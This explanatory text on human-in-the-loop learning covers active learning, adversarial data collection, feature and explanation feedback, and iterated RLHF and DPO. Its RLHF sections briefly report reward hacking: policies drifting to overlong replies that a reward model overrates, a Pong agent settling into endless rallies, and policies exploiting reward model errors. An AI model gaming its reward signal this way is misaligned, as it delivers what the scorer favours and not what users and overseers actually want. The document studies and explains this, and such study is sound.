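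Counting labels can also overstate the time saved. *dopanim* (2024) recorded how long people took to label photographs of easily confused animals. Uncertainty sampling gave higher accuracy for the same number of labels, but each image it selected took almost a second longer to label on average. *Reassessing Active Learning Adoption in Contemporary NLP* (2025), a survey of language researchers, lists uncertain savings among the main obstacles to using active learning, along with complicated setup and poor tools. A survey more than 15 years earlier had found the same three obstacles.

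### How selection goes wrong

A weak first model tends to choose cases poorly because its uncertainty scores may reflect the accidents of a tiny training set more than the difficulty of the cases. *Active Learning on a Budget* (2022) argues that a team with few labels should choose typical cases and move to unusual ones only when it has many labels. What counts as "few" depends on the model, since Uy's simple classifier was already ahead on the breast-cancer data at 25 labels. Two warning signs are that the ranking of the pool changes a lot when developers retrain on a different random starting sample, and that selected cases improve the held-out score more slowly than the same number of random ones. As a precaution, developers usually make the first batch entirely random. *Are Candidate Models Really Needed for Active Learning?* (2026) also mentions mixing random and uncertain cases while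 the model is still weak.

As rounds go by, the labelled set stops resembling the real cases. About 40% of the ads Google selected ended up in the positive class, though clickbait makes up less than 1% of traffic. A model trained on such a set may flag far too much. Developers can detect the shift by comparing the labelled set with a fresh random sample, looking at the share of each class, the length of the comments and the products they mention. *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning* (2021) shows how to correct for the resulting bias mathematically, and finds that it hurts simple models such as linear regression but can help neural networks generalise. However, a test set made of selected cases can't show how the model will do on ordinary ones.

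Labelling some cases wastes effort because the model can't learn them. *Mind Your Outliers!* (Karamcheti, Krishna and colleagues, 2021) tested eight selection methods on five models that answer questions about pictures, and none consistently beat random selection. The methods kept choosing questions that the models couldn't answer, such as "What is the word on the wall?" for a model that couldn't read. These questions made up 25% to 30% of the pool. When the researchers removed the least learnable half of the pool, the methods became two to three times as efficient as random selection, but removing only a tenth helped much less. The researchers identified the bad cases by training on the whole labelled pool. A team that is still labelling can't do that, but it can look for groups of similar cases that stay uncertain after several of them have been labelled and the model retrained. The software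 company might find comments like "it did it again", which nobody can classify without the customer's history. A "can't tell" button would let the employee take them out of the queue.

People also make more mistakes on the cases that a model finds hard. Forhad and Shi (2026), in *Deep Active Re-Labeling*, found that labelling errors could make active learning with deep neural networks worse than random selection. But when Uy simulated errors in up to 30% of labels, uncertainty sampling always kept an advantage on average, although on the breast-cancer data the advantage shrank more when the errors fell mainly on hard cases. The simulation started from 20 labels guaranteed to be correct, which a real team may not have. To check whether the selected cases are harder to label reliably, two employees can both label a set of selected cases and a set of random ones. If their kappa is much lower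 on the selected cases, the company should spend part of its budget on second labels, as Forhad and Shi propose, or give the hard cases to its best labellers, the approach in *Active Learning with Imperfect Labels* (2025).

The last and most awkward problem is that uncertainty sampling hides the model's confident mistakes. After round 2, the company's model might give a crash report a 0.98 probability of being "other". The entropy is then only 0.14 bits, so the comment goes to the bottom of the queue. The employee never sees it, the model never learns from it, and every label she does provide may be consistent with a working loop. A committee won't help if all its members learned the same mistake. These mistakes do show up among randomly chosen comments, when the employee disagrees with a label the model gave confidently.

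### Cases written to fool the model

Adversarial data collection is a direct way to find confident errors. A person writes an example, sees the model's answer at once, and often earns a bonus if the model is wrong. The main studies, from 2019 to 2022, used much weaker language models than today's, so they are better evidence of how people behave in this task than of how easily a current model fails.

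In an early three-round project, Nie and colleagues had people write sentences to fool a model that judged whether one text follows from another. *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues, 2021) reports that more rounds improved the model on adversarial examples, and that mixing old and new training data improved it on the original test too.

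Kaushik and colleagues then randomly assigned crowd workers to write questions about Wikipedia passages, either trying to fool one of two models or with no model present. Each worker wrote five questions per passage for $0.75, and workers in the adversarial groups earned another $0.15 for each question that fooled the model. Training on the adversarial questions usually helped on other adversarial tests, raising one model's share of exactly correct answers by as much as 9.3 percentage points. It usually hurt on ordinary tests from other datasets. BERT scored significantly higher on 9 of 12 outside datasets when trained on the questions written with no model present, and by more than 10 points on 6 of them.

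This may be because the bonus had produced another labelled set that didn't resemble the real cases. In the development sets, 148 of the ordinary questions began with "when", compared with 50 of those that had fooled BERT. Workers had probably learned that BERT was good at dates and stopped asking about them. Models also tended to do better when they trained on a random selection of the adversarial group's questions than when they trained only on those that had fooled BERT.

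Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, suspected that earlier projects had stopped too soon. They ran 20 rounds and retrained the model after each one. In each round, workers wrote 550 statements about the same ten paragraphs. For the first four rounds, ordinary data gave better results than adversarial data. By round 20, the model trained on adversarial data made 26% fewer errors than the one trained on ordinary data, on a test that experts had written without a model. Its accuracy was 84.4%, which implies about 79% for the model trained on ordinary data. People scored 93.2%.

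The adversarial examples cost about twice as much each, but Wallace and colleagues still considered them better value because accuracy with ordinary data had levelled off. But on tests unrelated to the ten paragraphs, neither kind of data improved the starting model. The long version therefore helped within a narrow subject that workers could cover thoroughly. It may suit a company with one product better than a team building a general assistant.

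Later projects relaxed the rules. In *Models in the Loop* (2021), writers earned a bonus for fooling the model but could also submit questions that didn't. The resulting data still improved performance considerably, although the training sets were small. *Collecting high-quality adversarial data for machine reading comprehension tasks* (2022) describes a team whose 100 questions fooled the model 45 times, though that count includes some wrongly scored answers. The team recommends letting writers try out the model before collection starts so they can form ideas about its weaknesses. At the software company, the employee could spend an hour writing awkward crash reports and keep them all, including those the model gets right.

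### How many random cases to keep

There is no standard share of random cases, so the company can start by deciding how rare an error it wants to catch. If one kind of confident error affects a share *q* of all comments, the chance that *n* random comments include at least one such error is 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ.

| Share of all comments affected | Random cases needed for a 95% chance of seeing one |
|---|---|
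| 5% | 59 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |

After a first round of only random cases, the employee might keep 20 of every 100 cases random. She would then have a good chance of seeing an error that occurs in 5% of cases within three more rounds, but would need about eight for an error that occurs in 2%. If eight rounds would take most of a year, 20 is too few. The other 80 could be mostly uncertain cases from different parts of the pool, plus some cases she has searched for or written and some already labeled cases to label again.

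Before training on a case, the company should record how it chose the case and what the model predicted. It should increase the random share when the random cases include confident errors, when a new product changes what customers write about, or when the selected cases stop improving the held-out score. Even a large random share will contain few examples of a rare class, so the employee should also search comments the model confidently labeled "other" for words such as "crash" and "freeze".

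## Correcting labels, features and explanations

A person reviewing a case can give just the right answer, or can also say which parts of the input should have led to it. In round 1, the software company's classifier flagged the comment "the crash is gone" as a fault report. Suppose it also flagged a genuine report from an Android user, but mainly because the word "Android" was common among the fault reports in its training data. The employee could give four kinds of feedback, listed from least to most informative.

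| Feedback | What the employee says | How developers change the model |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected label | "This comment is 'other'." | Add the comment to the training data and retrain |
| Marked feature | "The word 'gone' matters" or "'Android' doesn't" | Add or delete the word as an input, or make training favour or discount it |
| Edited rule or weight | "'Gone' should count heavily against 'fault'." | Change the number attached to the word, or add a rule that overrides the model |
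| Corrected explanation | "This is a fault, but not because the customer uses Android." | Train on altered copies of the comment, or penalise the model for relying on the word |

### From a label to a weight

Suppose the classifier uses logistic regression. It adds a constant to the weights of the words in a comment and turns the total, *s*, into a probability of "fault" with the formula 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˢ). If the constant is −1, "crash" has a weight of 3, and the other words in "the crash is gone" have weights of 0, then the total is 2 and the probability is 0.88.

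Training on a corrected label changes the weight of every word in the comment by the same amount. In one step, that amount is η(*y* − *p*), where *p* is the predicted probability of "fault", *y* is 1 for "fault" and 0 for "other", and η sets the size of the step. Here *y* − *p* is −0.88, so "the", "crash", "is" and "gone" each lose 0.88η. Only other labelled comments can show that "gone" was the word that mattered. Forty thank-you notes containing "crash" also lower the weight of "crash", which would explain the company's loss of recall in round 2.

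Naming a feature can save a lot of labelling. *Discriminative Feature Feedback with General Teacher Classes* (Bar Oz, Lechner and Sabato, 2025) studies learners that justify each prediction by pointing to an earlier example. If the learner calls a horse a zebra because of an earlier zebra, the teacher replies that this animal has no stripes. The paper constructs a problem in which a learner that receives only labels can make an unlimited number of mistakes, while one that also receives distinguishing features makes at most one. This result assumes that the teacher never errs. If the teacher can err, a problem that was learnable with few mistakes may no longer be.

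Editing a weight is even more direct. If the employee sets the weight of "gone" to −3, the total for "the crash is gone" falls to −1 and its probability to 0.27, so the model no longer flags it. But the same edit also affects "my saved files are gone", where "saved" and "files" each have a weight of 1. Its probability falls from 0.73 to 0.12, so the model no longer flags a report of lost data.

### Right for the wrong reason

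Correcting labels can't help much when the model's answers are already right. *Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017) gives an example using pictures of handwritten digits. Each picture had a small grey square in a random corner. The square's shade depended on the digit in the training pictures but was random in the test pictures. A neural network got 99.6% of the training pictures right but only 55% of the test pictures. The same kind of network scored 96% on the test when the digits had no squares.

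Someone checking the network's labels on the training pictures would have found almost nothing to correct, and the network would also have scored very well on a held-out test with the same link between shade and digit. To find the problem, a person needs to see how much each part of a picture affected the answer. One tool, LIME, estimates this by repeatedly changing parts of the input, recording the model's answers, and fitting a simple model to them. For one test picture, LIME showed that the network had mistaken a 7 for a 3 because of the square.

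Teso and Kersting (2018), in *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, turned such explanations into a form of feedback. In *explanatory interactive learning*, people correct the model's stated reasons as well as its answers. Their method, CAIPI, keeps the usual active-learning loop but changes what happens once a case has come up for review:

1. Show the person the case, the predicted label and the parts that LIME rates as most important.
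2. If the label is wrong, the person corrects it. If the label is right but the explanation includes irrelevant parts, the person marks them. If both are right, the person does nothing.
3. For each marked part, make several copies of the case that differ only in that part, and give them all the same label. These copies are called *counterexamples*.
4. Add the copies to the training data along with the case before retraining.

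If an image of a 7 had a misleading square, its copies would have squares of other shades but keep the label 7. With enough copies, the shade no longer predicts the digit.

The mathematics is easiest to see in a support vector machine, a classifier that leaves a gap between two classes. It gives each case a score of **w**·φ(*x*) + *b*, where φ(*x*) lists the features of case *x*, **w** lists their weights and *b* is a constant. Cases at the edge of the gap on the positive side score exactly 1. If two copies, *x*₁ and *x*₂, both lie on that edge, subtracting their scores gives **w**·(φ(*x*₁) − φ(*x*₂)) = 0. The copies differ only in the part the person marked, so that difference has no effect on the score.

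Teso and Kersting tested the counterexamples on pictures of clothing with the same kind of misleading square. Without corrections, a neural network scored 48% on the test. One counterexample for each training picture raised this to 82%, and adding more took it above 85%. Software made these corrections using the exact location of every square, and it never missed one. Real people would probably correct fewer pictures and make some mistakes.

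The effect of corrections also depended on the type of model. In another experiment, two rules for classifying small coloured pictures always gave the same answer, so labels couldn't show which one was right. Corrections moved the classifier towards the intended rule when it was a type that tended to use few features. They had little effect on a type that spread its weight over many features, since it could keep using both rules.

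CAIPI also misses some useful information. When the predicted label is wrong, it collects only the right label, so the employee who corrects the label on "the crash is gone" cannot say which word caused the error.

### A penalty for relying on irrelevant inputs

Ross and colleagues instead put the correction into the *loss*, the quantity that training tries to make as small as possible:

L = Σₙ Σₖ −yₙₖ log ŷₙₖ + λ₁ Σₙ Σⱼ (Aₙⱼ · ∂(Σₖ log ŷₙₖ)/∂xₙⱼ)² + λ₂ Σᵢ θᵢ²

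The subscript n stands for a case, k for a class and j for an input, such as one pixel.

- **Right answers:** yₙₖ is 1 if case n belongs to class k and 0 otherwise, and ŷₙₖ is the probability the model gives that class. The first term is the usual penalty for giving the right class a low probability.
- **Right reasons:** Aₙⱼ is 1 if a person has marked input j as irrelevant in case n, and 0 otherwise. The fraction beginning with ∂ is a slope, which measures how much the log probabilities, added over all classes, would change if that input changed slightly. Squaring it penalises influence in either direction. λ₁ sets the strength of this penalty.
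- **Small parameters:** θᵢ is one of the adjustable numbers inside the model. The last term discourages large values, and λ₂ sets its strength.

Ross and colleagues set λ₁ to 1,000 in most of their experiments. A marked pixel with a slope of 0.02 would then add 1,000 × 0.02² = 0.4 to the loss, about as much as giving the right digit a probability of 0.67. The network can avoid this penalty by learning to recognise the digit without depending on the pixel. When the researchers marked the grey squares as irrelevant, test accuracy returned to the level the network reached on ordinary digits.

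Developers normally choose λ₁ by trying several values on validation data, cases set aside for such choices. That doesn't work if the validation data contain the same misleading squares, because the model that relies on them most will score best. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ₁ until the first two terms are about the same size. Being wrong by a factor of ten made little difference, but a much larger penalty outweighed the first term so heavily that the network's predictions were no better than random guesses.

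People need to mark only some of the cases. On small coloured pictures like the ones Teso and Kersting later used, switching the network from one rule to the other took marks on about 1,000 pictures, or 5% of the data. Fifty were enough when every training batch included marked pictures. If nobody knows what to mark, the method can train a second model with a penalty for using the inputs the first relied on, so that it has to use others. An expert can then compare the two models.

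Counterexamples work with any model, but someone has to decide how to alter a marked part sensibly. The penalty avoids that step but works only with models whose gradients developers can calculate, and marks on single pixels may mean little to the person making them.

Marking a feature as irrelevant can also be the wrong correction. Ross and colleagues recount the case of a model that treated asthma as a sign of *lower* risk in pneumonia patients. Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but patients with asthma received better initial care, so their recorded outcomes were better. Marking asthma as irrelevant would weaken the false link without teaching the model that asthma raises the risk. To teach it that, the developers would need different outcome data or a correction that specifies whether asthma raises or lowers the risk.

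### When people choose the features

Wu, Weld and Heer (2019), in *Local Decision Pitfalls in Interactive Machine Learning*, tested what happens when people edit an ordinary model, without the known, planted fault and perfect corrections of the grey-square experiments. They gave each of 25 researchers and students with machine-learning training a classifier that judged whether film reviews were positive or negative. Each classifier had learned from 400 reviews and used about 6,460 words and short phrases as features.

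The participants considered 56 of the most informative features, one at a time. For each, the system trained one model with the feature and one without it, then showed the participant both models' F1 on 100 development reviews, along with ten examples of the word in use. If the participant called the word irrelevant, the system deleted it. Wu and colleagues then measured the finished classifiers on 2,500 test reviews that had not been used in the editing.

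| Average F1 | Before editing | After editing |
|---|---|---|
| Development reviews | 0.767 | 0.807 |
| Test reviews | 0.774 | 0.763 |

The development score had become misleading. The participants would have seen it rise by 0.04, but none of that gain carried over to the test reviews. The test score fell, but the fall was not statistically significant (p = 0.230), so the experiment doesn't establish that editing made these classifiers worse on average.

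Wu and colleagues followed this with 97,200 simulated runs on film reviews, tweets and emails, using three kinds of classifier. The simulated users accepted edits based on a word's emotional strength, the development score, or a mixture of the two. None of these approaches had a reliable overall effect. Editing helped on average with 500 labelled texts, had no clear effect with 1,000 and did harm with 5,000. It affected the final F1 much less than the amount of labelled data did, so the users' time would probably have been better spent on labelling.

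An edit that looks sensible can fail because a word's value depends on the words around it, as with "gone" in the company's comments. Deleting a word changes how the model treats every text that contains it, and the person has looked at only a few of those texts. Each deletion also changes what the remaining words contribute. Even when a participant's classifier finished with a better test score, its F1 rose and fell along the way.

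Chance also plays a part. The scores with and without a word differed by between 0.04 and 0.05 on average, which is only a handful of reviews out of 100. On such a small set, an edit with no effect can easily look useful, and someone who makes 56 decisions will keep some edits that help only on those reviews. But following the score can't be the whole explanation, because participants removed 28.3 words on average and the score supported only about half of those removals. They said they relied much more on their own knowledge of the words.

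That knowledge may have added little. Most people know that "awful" is a bad sign in a film review, but a model can learn the same thing from a few hundred labelled reviews. This would also explain why editing helped only when labels were scarce.

Wu and colleagues don't claim that their result applies to every kind of interactive machine learning, and current language models don't have a list of words for people to tick. But people who revise written instructions after looking at a few errors are also making local changes that affect many other cases. In the earlier study that He and colleagues describe, most people who repeatedly rewrote a language model's labelling instructions failed to improve its accuracy.

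### Counting the same evidence twice

People can also pass a model's own conclusions back to it. Daee, Peltola and colleagues (2017) studied this problem in *User Modelling for Avoiding Overfitting in Interactive Knowledge Elicitation for Prediction*. Suppose a model estimates from its training data a 0.8 probability that the word "heavy" is relevant to a product's rating. A person who sees this estimate and has no opinion of their own might also answer 0.8.

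If the model treats the person's answer as independent evidence, it multiplies odds of 4 to 1 from the data by odds of 4 to 1 from the answer. The result is 16 to 1, a probability of 0.94, even though the answer added no information. This *double use of training data* leads to overfitting when the original estimate came from a chance pattern.

Daee and colleagues correct for it by estimating what the person knew before seeing the model's estimate. They assume that people combine their own knowledge with the displayed estimate according to Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence. Dividing the odds of the person's answer by the odds of the displayed estimate therefore gives the person's own contribution. If the model displays 0.8, its odds are 4 to 1. An answer of 0.8 then contributes 4 ÷ 4 = 1, which leaves the estimate unchanged. An answer of 0.9 has odds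 of 9 to 1 and contributes 9 ÷ 4 = 2.25, which raises the probability to 0.9. Treating that answer as independent would have raised it to 0.97.

They tested this on a model that predicted star ratings from reviews of kitchen products. With 824 possible keywords and only 500 training reviews, the model could easily pick up chance patterns. They recruited 48 students and researchers and analysed the answers of 45. Each participant used sliders to rate the relevance of up to 70 keywords. The sliders started at zero for 23 participants and at the model's estimates for the other 22.

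| Condition | Average squared error on test reviews |
|---|---|
| No human feedback | 1.835 |
| Sliders started at zero | 1.749 |
| Sliders started at the model's estimates, answers used as given | 1.744 |
| Sliders started at the model's estimates, answers corrected | 1.705 |

The correction lowered the error for all 22 people who had seen the model's estimates, and it removed nearly all of the 0.46 correlation between their feedback and those estimates. Human feedback had already reduced the error by 0.091 before the correction reduced it by another 0.039, so double use had removed only part of the feedback's benefit.

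The result doesn't contradict the one from Wu and colleagues, because the procedures differed. People in this study gave their ratings in a single round, could skip words they were unsure about, and never saw a score that rewarded or punished each answer. Their ratings also changed probabilities instead of deleting words. Either study might have come out differently with the other's procedure. The correction also depends on people reasoning more consistently than they often do. A team that can't build such a correction could hide the model's estimates, since the group that didn't see them did almost as well as the group whose answers were used uncorrected.

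### Experiments that found gains

Wu and colleagues also describe a more encouraging experiment on "explanatory debugging", published by Kulesza and others in 2015. Their tool, EluciDebug, explained a text classifier's predictions and let people add, remove or reweight words. F1 generally rose as participants gave more feedback, and the explanations improved their understanding of the model. But Wu and colleagues point out that the tool had no separate development set. Without one, users can fit their edits to the test data and see no sign that the model is getting worse on new cases.

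For images, people can draw a boundary around the part that should matter. *Designing a Direct Feedback Loop between Humans and Convolutional Neural Networks* (Sun, Gao and colleagues, 2023) describes DeepFuse, a tool that displays a heatmap of the areas that influenced a prediction, suggests a better boundary and lets the user redraw it. Further training reduces both the prediction error and the mismatch between the heatmap and the boundary.

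Twelve people, most of them experienced developers, used DeepFuse on a classifier that labelled photographs as showing a man or a woman. Sun and colleagues had planted a flaw in the classifier by adding green stars to a third of the training photographs of men and none of the training photographs of women. They added stars only to photographs of women in both the set that participants examined and the test set.

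| Model | Test accuracy | Average overlap of heatmap with the person |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 47.6% | 0.12 |
| After ordinary further training | 79.0% | 0.26 |
| After training with corrected heatmaps | 82.95% | 0.39 |

All 12 corrected models beat the one with ordinary further training. But 31 of the roughly 35 percentage points gained came without any feedback on explanations. The other 4 are uncertain, because the comparison used only one ordinarily trained model and results vary between training runs. Every test photograph of a woman also had a star, so a model that ignored the stars could get the same accuracy score as one that now used a star to predict "woman". The heatmaps are better evidence that the corrections worked as intended.

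*Explainable Human-in-the-Loop Segmentation via Critic Feedback Signals* (Shaeri, Woo and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool for correcting errors in segmentation, in which a model assigns every pixel to a class such as sky, tree or building. A model may learn that blue areas are sky and then mislabel a blue building. The tool highlights likely errors, and a person selects a region and gives it the right class. The software then finds regions with similar colour and texture in other training images and applies the correction to the closest matches, leaving doubtful ones for a person to confirm. After people had corrected 50 images, the software could make 62% of the edits automatically.

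Accuracy here is the overlap between predicted and true regions, averaged over the classes. On 480 difficult outdoor images, split so that no location appeared in both training and test sets, one model's accuracy rose from 59.7% to 68.5%. On two standard benchmarks, the same model gained less than 3 percentage points. Corrections took 24 seconds per image, compared with 95 seconds for labelling every pixel.

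Shaeri and colleagues describe the corrections as evidence about why the model failed, but the correction term in their loss is the ordinary prediction error on the corrected pixels, with extra weight. A second term does the same for matching regions in other images. The main accuracy figures compare a model that had these extra labels with one that didn't. The gain could therefore come from well-chosen labels and their spread to similar regions, without the model receiving any information about why it failed.

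### When a correction is likely to help

The largest gains came where the training data contained a shortcut that would fail on new cases and that a person could recognise. Marking a grey square as irrelevant gives a model information that its training labels don't contain, while marking "awful" as negative mostly repeats what the labels already contain. Labels can also lack useful information because there are too few of them, which fits the gains that Wu and colleagues found with 500 texts and Daee and colleagues with 500 reviews.

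How the developers apply the correction probably matters too. A penalty or a changed probability lets strong evidence in the data outweigh a person's mistake, but deleting a feature doesn't. Pointing the model towards the right inputs also helps. When Ross and colleagues trained a network to ignore everything except the corners of the coloured pictures, it reached 95% accuracy with fewer than 100 examples, compared with almost 10,000 without that guidance. When they trained it to ignore only the corners, accuracy fell until it had enough data to learn the other rule. None of these experiments varied all the conditions separately, so they can't show which matters most.

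For the software company, "Android" is a good candidate for a corrected explanation. The employee knows that the word's link with faults may disappear after the next release, and the developers can copy a comment and change the device it names. The developers should then test the model on real comments that break the pattern, such as thank-you notes from Android users and fault reports from iPhone users. The meaning of "gone", however, depends on the sentence, so the employee should leave its weight alone and label more comments that use it in both ways.

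The annotator should mark irrelevant words before she sees the model's estimates or how each mark affects a score. To find out whether her explanations are worth the effort, the developers can train a second model on the same comments using only her labels, then compare the two models on held-out comments.

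## Training a language model on repeated rounds of human comparisons

The software company now wants a language model to draft replies to customers who report faults. Many replies could be good, so the employee can't mark one as correct the way she labelled comments "fault" or "other". She could score each reply out of ten, but single ratings are noisy, and it is easier to pick the better of two replies to the same message. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) asked for comparisons for this reason when they trained simulated robots and game-playing agents in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They found that people compared short clips of behaviour more consistently than they scored them.

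The usual name for this kind of training is *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF. In reinforcement learning, a model tries out actions or answers, receives a score for each, and becomes more likely to repeat the ones that scored well. Developers normally begin with a language model that they have already trained on examples of good answers. A round then has five steps:

1. **Sample answers.** The current policy writes two or more replies to each of many customer messages.
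2. **Compare them.** A person reads two replies to the same message and picks the better one.
3. **Fit a reward model.** Developers train a second model, the *reward model*, to give each reply a score, so that the replies people preferred get higher scores.
4. **Train the policy.** The policy writes more replies, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. A penalty limits how far the policy drifts from where it started.
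5. **Collect again.** People compare replies from the new policy, and the next round begins.

The reward model saves human time by letting training use far more replies than anyone could read. Christiano and colleagues trained agents with human feedback on less than 1% of the agents' behaviour.

### From choices to scores

Most reward models use the *Bradley-Terry* formula, which dates from 1952. If the reward model gives reply A a score of r(A) and reply B a score of r(B), the predicted probability that a person prefers A is

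P(A preferred to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

This is the curve that turned word weights into a probability of "fault" in the company's classifier.

| Score of A minus score of B | Predicted share of people who prefer A |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 62% |
| 1 | 73% |
| 2 | 88% |
| 4 | 98% |

The loss is −log P, where P is the probability the model gave to the reply the person chose. If A scores 1.5 and B scores 0.5, the model predicts a 73% chance that the person will choose A. If the person chooses A, the loss is 0.31 and training widens the gap between the scores slightly. If the person chooses B, the loss is 1.31 and training pushes almost three times as hard to narrow the gap (a gradient of 0.73 against 0.27).

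The reward model uses the difference between two replies' scores to predict which one a person will prefer, so adding 10 to every score would leave its predictions unchanged. A rise in the average score from one round's reward model to the next therefore doesn't show that the replies improved.

The formula also implies that people almost never pick the worse reply when the gap is large, but people sometimes misread or click the wrong button. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that any given choice was random. The formula can also hide disagreement between people. If half the company's customers strongly prefer short replies and half strongly prefer detailed ones, it gives both kinds the same score, just as it would if no customer had a preference.

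### The limit on drift

During training, the policy doesn't receive the reward model's score alone. In the usual version, the reward for reply y to message x is

R = r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) ÷ π₀(y|x))

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the policy being trained assigns to the reply, π₀(y|x) is the probability that the starting policy assigned to it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If training has made a reply 20 times as likely, the log of that ratio is about 3, so with β = 0.1 the penalty is 0.3 and a score of 2 falls to 1.7. The average of this log ratio over the policy's own replies is the *KL divergence*, a standard measure of how far a policy has moved from its starting point.

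A large β keeps the policy close to answers the reward model can score accurately but leaves little room for improvement, while a small β lets the policy move far toward answers the reward model scores too highly.

### Why the comparisons have to be fresh

A reward model is reliable only for answers similar to the ones people compared. Suppose the company's first policy writes replies of 50 to 150 words, and the employee tends to prefer the longer ones because they contain more instructions. The reward model may learn to score longer replies higher, which works fairly well within that range. But training pushes the policy towards higher scores, so it may start writing repetitive 600-word replies, and no comparison in the data shows that these are bad. If the employee compares some of them in round 2, the next reward model can learn where length stops helping.

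Each update to the language model changes the replies that the reward model has to judge. The company's fault classifier didn't have this problem, because retraining it didn't change what customers wrote.

Christiano and colleagues demonstrated the problem by gathering comparisons only at the start of training. In this test, software made the comparisons using each task's true score. On the video game Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, which led to endless, repetitive rallies. The reward model had captured only part of the goal. When people made comparisons throughout training, they could teach complicated behaviour quickly. One simulated robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons in under an hour.

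*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes repeated rounds of collecting human comparisons for a chatbot at the AI company Anthropic. Crowd workers talked with the model and chose between two responses at each turn. Roughly every week, the researchers added the new comparisons to the old ones, trained new reward models and policies, and had the workers talk with the new policies. They kept several versions in use at once because a policy's answers become less varied as it trains.

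A controlled test compared two policies trained on datasets of equal size. One learned from about 44,000 comparisons of early models' answers. The other's dataset was split evenly among comparisons of answers from early models, answers that an earlier reward model had picked as the best of several, and answers from the regularly updated policies. Crowd workers clearly preferred the second policy. Dataset size can't explain this preference, but the test compared only two training runs, and the answers picked by the reward model may account for part of the gain.

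Later rounds are also harder to learn from, because the better answer is less obvious when both are fairly good. The last reward model agreed with workers on 74% of held-out comparisons between early models' answers, but on only 67% of comparisons between the updated policies' answers.

### Repeated and one-off collection since 2025

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds with a small language model. A much larger reward model replaced the human labellers, so the researchers could check at any time how it scored the policy's answers. They set β to 0.0001, which let the policy drift a long way.

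In round 1, the labeller's average score fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. By round 4, the score stayed positive at that divergence, even when the researchers trained the reward model only on the newest comparisons. New comparisons therefore helped even without a larger dataset. Training on the comparisons from every round worked better still, though it also used several times as much data. The gains flattened after three rounds, and after four rounds the policy could still exploit the reward model slightly.

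The safest way to start each round was to train the original fine-tuned model against the new reward model. When the researchers instead continued from the previous round's policy, further training did not remove the bad behaviors it had learned, and its average score never rose above zero in rounds 3 and 4. This is a good reason for a team to keep its original model as well as all its comparisons.

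In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind compared training schedules on a nine-billion-parameter language model. One-off training collected all its comparisons on the starting model's answers. A periodic version retrained the language model and the reward model after every 25,600 comparisons, and a continuous version updated both after every 64. The most elaborate version also estimated the reward model's uncertainty and used it to choose which answers to compare. With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, this version performed as well as one-off training with 200,000.

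That tenfold saving comes from the whole method, including how it selects answers to compare, so it doesn't measure the value of freshness alone. Oh and colleagues, by contrast, found almost no gain from selecting which pairs to compare. Asghari and colleagues also project a thousandfold saving at a million comparisons, but they extrapolate from much smaller runs. A model that Google had trained on real human feedback chose the preferred answer in every comparison and judged the final results, so a policy that learned to exploit that model's errors would have looked better.

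Asghari and colleagues found that models trained with earlier methods of continuously updating improved for a while and then collapsed. They prevented the collapse by adding a small positive amount to every training signal.

*Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (2025) also reports consistent gains from repeated rounds, and recommends building a new set of comparisons for each round if there are enough people to label them. Repeated collection is very likely better than one-off collection, but a tenfold saving is unlikely with real people. Unlike the people in earlier studies, the simulated labellers in the experiments by Wolf and by Asghari didn't get tired or change their criteria between rounds.

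### Training without a separate reward model

*Direct preference optimisation*, or DPO, trains the policy on people's choices without fitting a reward model first. Rafailov and colleagues introduced it in 2023. Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, set out the derivation. For any reward r and drift penalty β, the best possible policy is

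π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) × e^(r(x, y)/β) ÷ Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities of all possible replies add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x) ÷ π₀(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

Two replies to the same message have the same Z(x), so it cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. Putting the remaining gap into the Bradley-Terry formula gives a loss that depends only on the policy:

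L = −log σ(β log(π(A|x) ÷ π₀(A|x)) − β log(π(B|x) ÷ π₀(B|x)))

A is the reply the person chose, B is the one they rejected, and σ(z) is 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ᶻ). Training lowers the loss by making A more likely relative to B than it was at the start. With β = 0.1, a score gap of 1 means this relative likelihood has grown by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000. Small changes to each word can produce this factor, because a reply's probability is the product of the probabilities of its words. In a reply of 100 words, making each word about 10.5% more likely would be enough.

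DPO is simpler than fitting a reward model and then running reinforcement learning, but one-off DPO also relies on old comparisons. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that the policy eventually writes text that looks nothing like the pairs it is learning from. *Online DPO* continually replaces those pairs. The current policy writes several answers, a reward model scores them, and the highest- and lowest-scoring answers become the next training pair. This brings back the reward model that DPO had removed. Developers can also update the model that writes the answers once every several training steps, which *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) calls "semi-online".

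DPO often works better when a model is trained on comparisons of its own recent answers. In *Preference Learning Unlocks LLMs' Psycho-Counseling Skills* (2025), models trained on a fixed set of comparisons improved and then got worse. Models trained on comparisons of their own answers were more stable, and a model with three billion parameters sometimes outperformed one with eight billion. But *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) found that a model's own answers were three times as effective as fixed data for Llama-3 and only 0.4 times as effective for Zephyr. The paper's explanation is that a model first needs varied answers to learn what people like, and benefits from high-quality answers later. If that is right, a team could begin with answers from several models and switch in later rounds to answers from the model being trained.

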